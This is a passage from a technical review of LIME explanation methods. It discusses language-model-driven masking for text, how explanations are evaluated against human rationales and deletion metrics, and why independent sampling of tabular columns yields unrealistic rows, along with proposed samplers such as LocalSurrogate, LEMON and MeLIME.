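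Random masks would give the classifier more influence over the explanation. If the mask covers only "film", no replacement is likely to turn the review negative, and this failure shows that the words that determined the prediction were still in place. Steering the masks towards important words makes such failures rarer, which removes some of the evidence about the classifier.

Letting a language model choose which words to mask can also hide the kind of flaw that LIME is meant to expose. A model rewriting a message about atheism to sound Christian would be unlikely to mask "Posting", the header word that Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier relied on. If the word is never masked, it appears in every sample, and the surrogate cannot measure its effect.

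Boundary infill can also give weight to a word that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier ignores praise, reacts only to insults, and gives "A superb film" a score of 0.9. Deleting "superb" does not change the score, so LIME correctly gives the word no weight. If boundary infill replaces "superb" with "dreadful", the score drops to 0.1 and "superb" gets a positive weight because of a word the review never contained. This weight is useful to someone who wants to know how to change the prediction, but it is wrong as an explanation of what the classifier used.

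For SST-2 and CoLA, the marked words also came partly from a language model. Mihaila and colleagues call these marks human annotations, but they explain in an appendix that they chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet to draft them and had two people check the drafts. A later Claude model wrote LIME-LLM's samples, so LIME-LLM may agree with the marks partly because the two models are related. That can't fully explain the agreement, because Gemini 3 Flash did as well as Claude on SST-2 and better on HateXplain, where people made the marks themselves.

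### Agreement with people and fidelity to the model

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The scores that Mihaila and colleagues call "explanation fidelity" measure plausibility, because they are based on agreement with marked words.

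In the preparatory work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a tuned prompt reproduced hand-marked words with an F1 score of 0.69 on SST-2 and 0.81 on CoLA, without running the BERT classifiers. A list made this way would probably do well in the test of 150 texts, yet it would be the same for every classifier, so a good result doesn't show that a list explains a particular classifier. Restricting the test to correct predictions doesn't help much, because a classifier can be right for a bad reason, as the wolf classifier was when it identified wolves by the snow.

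The words people mark are not a reliable standard of fidelity either. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) finds, across six datasets, that these words don't necessarily score well on automatic measures of fidelity, and that scores differ widely between models and between classes. On HateXplain, *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that blanking out Integrated Gradients' top words lowers accuracy sharply, although the method misses many of the words people marked because it concentrates on a few toxic keywords. If the classifier reacts mainly to those keywords, the method's short list is more faithful than the human one, yet it loses points for disagreeing with it.

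LLiMe's developers relied on other measures. Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models-Based Local Explanations of Text Classifiers*, an earlier chapter on the same approach, report that it beat well-known methods on marginal gain, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The last two come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text explanations. If $R$ is the set of highlighted words, they are

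$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_R)$$

where $x_{\setminus R}$ is the text without the highlighted words and $x_R$ contains nothing else. Comprehensiveness is a one-step deletion test, so it should be high. Sufficiency should be low, because the highlighted words alone should keep the output where it was.

Like deletion tests on images, both measures should favour methods that remove content the way they do, in this case by deleting words. In a similar test by Pham and colleagues, input marginalization ranked last of four methods when words were deleted and first when they were replaced with BERT's suggestions. A lead for language-model samples on the standard versions of these measures would therefore be fairly strong evidence in their favour, stronger than LIME-LLM's agreement scores. Such a lead is also hard to reconcile with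 LLiMe's poor results in Mihaila and colleagues' comparison, though the two evaluations measure different things.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also conflict. A classifier might give 0.9 to any review containing "superb" or "moving" and 0.1 to the rest. For the review "superb and moving", an explanation that highlights only "superb" has a perfect sufficiency of 0, because that word alone keeps the score at 0.9. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, which is poor, because the score stays at 0.9 when "superb" is deleted and "moving" remains. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that these measures can rank two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice between the measures must depend on the explanation's purpose, such as telling a rejected borrower the reasons for the decision.

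Deletion tests are harder to interpret when the black-box model is itself a large language model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the model may answer from its own knowledge regardless of the text, and that unnatural text can trigger unrelated behaviour such as a refusal. Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM only on BERT-based classifiers, so their results do not show how this problem affects it.

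A better test would use a classifier known to depend on particular words. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with models whose important words they could look up, and a similar check is possible for a BERT classifier. A researcher could add a meaningless word to most of the positive reviews in the training data, confirm that the trained classifier depends on it, and see whether each method ranks it first. No annotator would mark that word, so a method could not pass just by choosing the words people would choose. LIME-LLM could pass only if its language model selected the word for masking.

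## Independently drawn values: LIME on tables

A perturbed table row is complete, unlike a perturbed photograph with holes or a perturbed sentence with missing words. Each value LIME writes into the row could have come from a real row, but the combination of values can be impossible.

### How the official code draws a row

The official code, *lime tabular*, draws quartile bins for all the samples one column at a time, independently of the other columns. It uses the row being explained only after these draws, to fill in the masks.

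LIME's documentation describes an option to centre the draws on the row, but the option has no effect in the code unless the user also turns off the bins. Even then, it only moves the centre of the draws, which keep the spread of the whole training column.

LIME's default samples cover the whole range of the training data. With ten numerical columns, a sample falls in the same bin as the explained row in two or three columns on average, and in all ten about once in a million draws. Because the default kernel barely reduces the weight of distant samples, a column's coefficient is close to the model's average output inside the row's bin minus its average output outside it, with all the other columns varying over their full range.

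Discretising changes what a coefficient means. Without bins, it is a slope that estimates how much the output changes as the value rises. With bins, it estimates whether a value in the row's bin raises the output compared with a value elsewhere. Sokol and colleagues argue that this comparison makes the default table version local, since the samples themselves are not. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) derives an explicit formula for the coefficients with many samples, and the formula depends on the row only through its bins. Two rows that share every bin therefore get the same explanation for a label, even if the model's predictions for them differ.

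Binning the values doesn't restore the links between columns. Ribeiro (2016) put better sampling for tables on a to-do list in the software's repository and suggested "some form of conditional sampling", which would draw each value based on the others.

### A worked example: height and weight

Suppose a table of schoolchildren of different ages has columns for height and weight with a correlation of 0.9, and both follow a bell curve. Let $h$ and $w$ be the two values in standard deviations from the mean. Then 95% of real children lie inside the ellipse

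$$\frac{h^2 - 1.8\,hw + w^2}{0.19} \le 5.99$$

The left side is the squared Mahalanobis distance, the measure that Ademi and colleagues used for portraits. It is easier to handle after a change of axes. Let $s = (h+w)/\sqrt{2}$ stand for overall size and $t = (h-w)/\sqrt{2}$ for the mismatch between height and weight. Among real children, $s$ has a variance of 1.9 and $t$ a variance of only 0.1, and the ellipse becomes

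$$\frac{s^2}{1.9} + \frac{t^2}{0.1} \le 5.99$$

If LIME draws height and weight independently from normal distributions, $s$ and $t$ both have a variance of 1. The mismatch then has ten times its real variance. The share of samples inside the ellipse is

$$\int_{-3.37}^{3.37} \varphi(s)\left[2\,\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{0.1\,(5.99 - s^2/1.9)}\right) - 1\right] ds \approx 0.54$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it up to a given point. So 46% of the samples fall outside a region that excludes only 5% of real children.

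This calculation is for LIME without bins. The default setting, which uses bins, gives a similar share because it roughly preserves each column's distribution. With bins, one in eight samples, or about 625 of the default 5,000, pairs a height in the top quarter with a weight in the bottom quarter, or the reverse. Fewer than 3 in 1,000 real children have such a combination.

If the children average 140 cm and 36 kg, with standard deviations of 20 cm and 12 kg, LIME can produce a child who is 180 cm tall and weighs 12 kg. Each value is only two standard deviations from its mean, but the row's squared distance from the mean is 80. The chance of a real child being at least that far from the mean is $e^{-40}$, or about four in a billion billion.

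The problem grows with the number of linked columns. In a table with five such pairs, each independent of the others, about 77% of real rows lie inside all five ellipses, but only 4.5% of LIME's samples do.

These rows can change the coefficients. Suppose a classifier's output is 0.8 too high for children in the top quarter of height and the bottom quarter of weight, a combination its training data hardly contained. LIME explains the prediction for a child in the top quarter of both. If LIME weights all samples equally, a quarter of those with top-quarter height have bottom-quarter weight, so the error adds 0.8/4 = 0.20 to the coefficient for height. Of the samples whose weight is outside the top quarter, one in twelve has the faulty combination, which lowers the coefficient for weight by 0.8/12 ≈ 0.07. The explanation therefore makes height look important because of an error that affects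 almost no real child.

Samples of tall, light children also help LIME distinguish a model that relies only on height from one that relies only on weight, which is consistent with Janzing and colleagues' case for replacing values independently. However, Ademi and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit a gap between the samples and real data to make explanations misleading.

### Testing whether the samples match real data

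Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested statistically whether LIME's samples could have come from the same distribution as real inputs, and whether the model's outputs on the two sets could have come from one distribution. They call a difference in the inputs "data shift" and one in the outputs "label shift". Their data were the texts and photographs of the original LIME experiments, so the results apply to tables only by analogy.

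They used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which searches a family of functions $\mathcal{F}$ for the one whose average differs most between two sets:

$$\text{MMD}(X, Z) = \sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} g(x) - \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z} g(z) \right)$$

If the family of functions is rich enough, the MMD of two distributions is zero only when they are identical. A measured value above the threshold is too large to attribute to chance at the 5% significance level.

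For the texts, Rahnama and Boström trained a support vector machine on 1,079 newsgroup messages about atheism or Christianity and explained its output for "atheism" on 717 others. They compared the samples for each message with the $n$ training messages most similar to it. For photographs, they explained the top label that Inception V3 gave to about 200 ImageNet pictures. Finding the nearest training pictures would have taken too much computing, so they compared the samples with random training pictures from the predicted class. The table gives the share of tests that found a difference.

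| $n$ | Texts, inputs | Texts, outputs | Photographs, inputs | Photographs, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 33% | 43% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | over 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

They also scored fidelity as $1/(|f(x)-g(x)|+1)$, where $f$ is the model's output and $g$ is the surrogate's. They found that the scores for the texts were "not much better than random" and that the average for the photographs was even lower. In some cases, fidelity was lower where the shift was larger. They concluded that random perturbation is not a reliable way to generate data for LIME and suggested drawing samples from training examples near the one being explained.

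The tests show that the two sets differ, but not that the samples are unrealistic. They would also detect a difference between a thousand realistic variations of one husky photograph and a random set of husky photographs, because the variations would all show the same dog in the same place. Label shift is ambiguous too, because LIME relies on the outputs changing when it removes something important.

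Rahnama and Boström also report that the divergence increases with $n$. On photographs, it rose from 6.56 at $n = 50$ to 65.32 at $n = 500$, almost exactly in proportion to $n$. An estimated distance between two fixed distributions should level off as the samples grow, so these figures are probably a test statistic that includes $n$ as a factor, in which case the increase doesn't mean that the shift is growing.

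The method would suit tables better than photographs. LIME's default samples for tables cover the full range of every column, so one could compare them with the whole training set instead of one row's neighbours. Because the samples aren't concentrated around a single example, any difference would come mostly from drawing each column independently, which breaks the relationships between columns.

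### Where sampling mattered little

In *LIME and Sampling*, a chapter written at LMU Munich, Gruber describes drawing columns separately as a "total loss of the covariance structure" and warns that unrealistic rows near the explained one could distort the surrogate. He found no such distortion and suggests that most common models behave smoothly where data are sparse. But his experiments were unlikely to reveal one, because they measured how much the coefficients varied between runs, and a distortion that recurs in every run doesn't add to that variation.

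He used the R version of LIME on Boston Housing, with 12 numerical columns, and on a bike-rental table whose columns he had all made categorical. In most experiments, he explained ten random rows ten times each and averaged the standard deviations of the coefficients. The number of columns had no clear effect on stability. On the bike data, the coefficients were almost equally stable whether the explained row had the most common or the rarest category in every column, but on the housing data they varied more for an extreme row than for an average one.

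Larger samples and a smoother black-box model mattered much more, and both made the coefficients steadier throughout. XGBoost builds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors that remain. When Gruber added trees, LIME became less stable for as long as the training error kept falling.

Gruber also found bins consistently less stable than either a normal distribution for each column or kernel density estimation, which builds a smooth curve from the data. That comparison is rough, because a binned coefficient is a difference between two ranges and an unbinned one is a slope, so their standard deviations are on different scales. His density estimates also treat each column separately, so although they match each column's shape better than a normal distribution does, they still produce tall children who weigh 12 kg.

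### Locality and realism

Proposals for better table samples have two different aims. Some try to keep samples close to the explained row or to the decision boundary, the border where the model's answer changes. Others try to make the samples resemble real rows. The height and weight example shows how far one aim serves the other:

| How the samples arise | Share outside the 95% region |
|---|---|
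| Real children | 5% |
| Columns drawn separately around the training mean | 46% |
| The same, around a child two standard deviations above average in both | 73% |
| Columns drawn separately around a child one standard deviation above average in both, with 0.3 times the usual spread | 2% |
| Real children with random noise of 0.3 standard deviations added to each column | 13% |

Centring the samples on an unusual child without reducing their spread makes them less realistic. Samples drawn close to a fairly typical child can be realistic even though the sampling ignores the correlation, as long as their spread is narrower than the data's in every direction.

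### Sampling around the decision boundary

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) argue in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that when LIME samples over the whole table, columns that matter everywhere can hide those that matter only near the explained row. On artificial data shaped like two interlocking half-moons, LIME produced similar boundaries for three widely separated points, although the model's boundary ran in a different direction near each.

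Their method, LocalSurrogate, generates points in a growing sphere around the row until it finds one that the model puts in another class. It then draws samples evenly from a sphere around that point and fits a linear surrogate to them. Centring the sphere on the boundary makes the samples likely to include both classes, whereas a small sphere around the row might contain only one.

Laugel and colleagues measured local fidelity by drawing new points evenly from a small sphere around the explained row and using the AUC to score how well the surrogate separated the model's two classes there. The sphere's radius was 5% of the distance from the explained row to the furthest row in the dataset. The black-box models were random forests. LIME-K is LIME with a narrower kernel tuned for each dataset.

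| Dataset | LIME | LIME-K | LocalSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit-card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the half-moons, a narrower kernel did almost as well as the new sampling. On the four real datasets, narrowing the kernel made little difference, and LocalSurrogate beat it by 0.09 to 0.15. But both the samples and the test points come from spheres that ignore correlations, so the scores don't measure performance on realistic rows specifically. The search for the nearest boundary can also end in a region with no data. For a tall, heavy child, the nearest change of class might lie among tall, light children, where the position of the model's boundary is largely arbitrary.

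Sokol and colleagues object that these experiments used LIME with discretisation turned off, which removes the step that makes the table version local. They argue that the two methods therefore cannot be compared, and that the improvements do not apply to LIME as most people run it.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't mean default LIME would have scored higher. If the small test sphere lies entirely within the row's bins, every test point has a mask of all ones, so the binned surrogate makes the same prediction for all of them. Its AUC is then 0.5, no better than guessing. The test is about where the boundary runs near the row, while binned LIME compares the row's range of values with the other ranges.

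Sokol and colleagues recommend drawing rows first and sorting them into bins afterwards, rather than recommending a single best sampler. This order avoids the random step that turns bins back into numbers and allows a sampler that keeps the correlations. They caution that such a sampler must be local and produce rows with different predictions. In their example on Iris, a small table of flower measurements, some samplers had trouble finding the nearest boundary when the chosen flower was far from it.

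### Drawing directly from the neighbourhood

LEMON, a method from 2023, also aims at locality but stays centred on the row. Like GLIME, it draws more samples where LIME's kernel would give more weight. In the simplest case, it fills a ball of radius $r$ evenly:

$$z = x + r\,U^{1/d}\,\frac{Y}{\lVert Y \rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the row, $d$ is the number of columns, $Y$ is a list of $d$ independent normal numbers that sets the direction, and $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The exponent $1/d$ is needed because most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. With 13 columns, half the samples are in the outermost 5% of the radius.

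The LEMON paper first tested both methods on artificial models whose best linear explanation was known. With narrow kernels, LIME's coefficients were far from that explanation once there were 10 to 20 columns, because hardly any samples landed near the row being explained, while LEMON's stayed close. Gruber found no such effect from adding columns, but he kept LIME's wide default kernel and measured variation between runs rather than error.

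They then compared LEMON with LIME on three real datasets with 9 to 32 columns, using three types of model and six kernel widths. The surrogate's error on 50,000 new points was lower with LEMON in all 54 combinations, by 51% on average. The new points came from the same kind of neighbourhood that LEMON samples. This is a reasonable test of how efficiently each method fits that neighbourhood, since LIME's weights are meant to favour it too, but it doesn't measure how realistic the samples are.

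With a wide kernel, LEMON's neighbourhood can lie mostly outside the data. With LIME's default width on the breast-cancer table, the evaluation points were on average 2,409 units from the explained row, compared with 492 for real rows. LEMON's developers acknowledge that their samples can be out of distribution and suggest an extension that would estimate the density of the real rows within the radius and sample from it.

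*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) combines LEMON's sampling with a surrogate made of straight pieces that meet at chosen values. The paper reports an average error 32% lower than the baseline methods across five datasets. The surrogate can follow a curved boundary and capture interactions between columns, but the samples still come from a ball that ignores correlations.

### Sampling from an estimated density

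To produce realistic samples, MeLIME (2020) estimates the density of the training data and draws from that estimate near the explained row. One way to estimate the density is to place a small bell curve on every training row across all columns at once. Sampling from this estimate means picking a real row and adding a little noise to each value. Unlike Gruber's column-by-column estimates, this keeps most of the correlation between columns. In the height and weight example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 lowers the correlation from 0.9 to 0.9/1.09, or about 0.83, and puts 13% of the samples outside the 95% region instead of 46%.

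MeLIME's developers tested it on tables, images and text, and report more meaningful explanations than those of other techniques. On handwritten digits, for example, they preferred its results to those of three methods that use a network's internals. But judging how meaningful an explanation looks is closer to assessing its plausibility than its fidelity. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists as MeLIME's limitation that setting it up requires domain knowledge, for instance to choose the noise level. With too little noise, the samples are copies of the few real rows nearby, and with too much, they again include unrealistic rows such as tall, light children.

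Realistic samples also make the coefficients harder to estimate. If height and weight keep a correlation of 0.9, the random error of each slope is $1/\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2}$, or about 2.3, times as large as with independent columns and the same number of samples. LIME would need about five times as many samples for the same precision. If the surrogate also misses a curve in the model's response, part of the effect of height can end up in the coefficient for weight, much as the effect of the hair was attributed to the eyes in the portrait example.

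### New distributions and new surrogates

Some recent work changes the distribution of the perturbations without modelling the links between columns. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, in *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, explained classifiers that recognise attacks in network traffic. They combined five perturbation distributions (Beta, Gamma, Gaussian, Pareto and Weibull) with three surrogates (ridge regression, a decision tree and a random forest). They used 5,000 samples for each explanation and repeated it 30 times.

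Pareto and Beta samples usually gave the most consistent lists of the top ten columns. A decision-tree surrogate with Pareto samples had the highest Jaccard index, 0.99, while one combination with Gaussian samples reached only 0.71. The researchers describe Pareto, Beta and Gamma as close to the data manifold. Network traffic contains many small values and a few huge ones, so a skewed distribution may well match single columns better than a bell curve. However, they report no measure of how realistic the samples were, and matching each column better doesn't restore the links between columns. The results also come from just three test rows per classifier.

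They report an R-squared of nearly 1 for the decision-tree surrogate and as low as 0.047 for ridge regression. A tree with no size limit can give every sample its own leaf and reproduce the outputs exactly, so a perfect score on the samples it was fitted to would mean little. Comparing R-squared across the five distributions has the same weakness as with MPS-LIME, because each score comes from different samples.

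Bouyahia and Kalogeratos keep LIME's perturbation step and replace only the surrogate, using a neural decision tree. They fit an ordinary decision tree to the samples, convert it into a small neural network in which each hard yes-or-no split becomes gradual, and then train the network to match the black-box outputs more closely.

The tests covered eight datasets, with a neural network as the black-box model. The neural tree's R-squared was higher than an ordinary tree's on all eight and higher than a linear surrogate's on seven. On California Housing, the linear surrogate scored 0.30, the ordinary tree 0.89 and the neural tree 0.96. The exception was Ames Housing, where the linear surrogate scored 0.87 and the neural tree 0.71. The neural tree was less stable on some datasets, most clearly on handwritten digits, where the similarity between runs was 0.82, compared with 0.98 for the linear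 surrogate.

These R-squared values are easier to compare than those for different samplers, because all three surrogates use the same perturbation method. But a surrogate that fits unrealistic rows more closely also reproduces the model's odd behaviour on them more closely. A tree may still limit the effect of that behaviour on the explanation better than a linear surrogate. In the example of the faulty classifier, the linear surrogate spreads the error over the coefficients for height and weight, whereas a tree can put the tall, light children in a separate leaf and leave the prediction for a tall, heavy child almost unchanged. Column importances computed from the whole tree would still include the error, so the user would have to read the rule that applies to the explained row.
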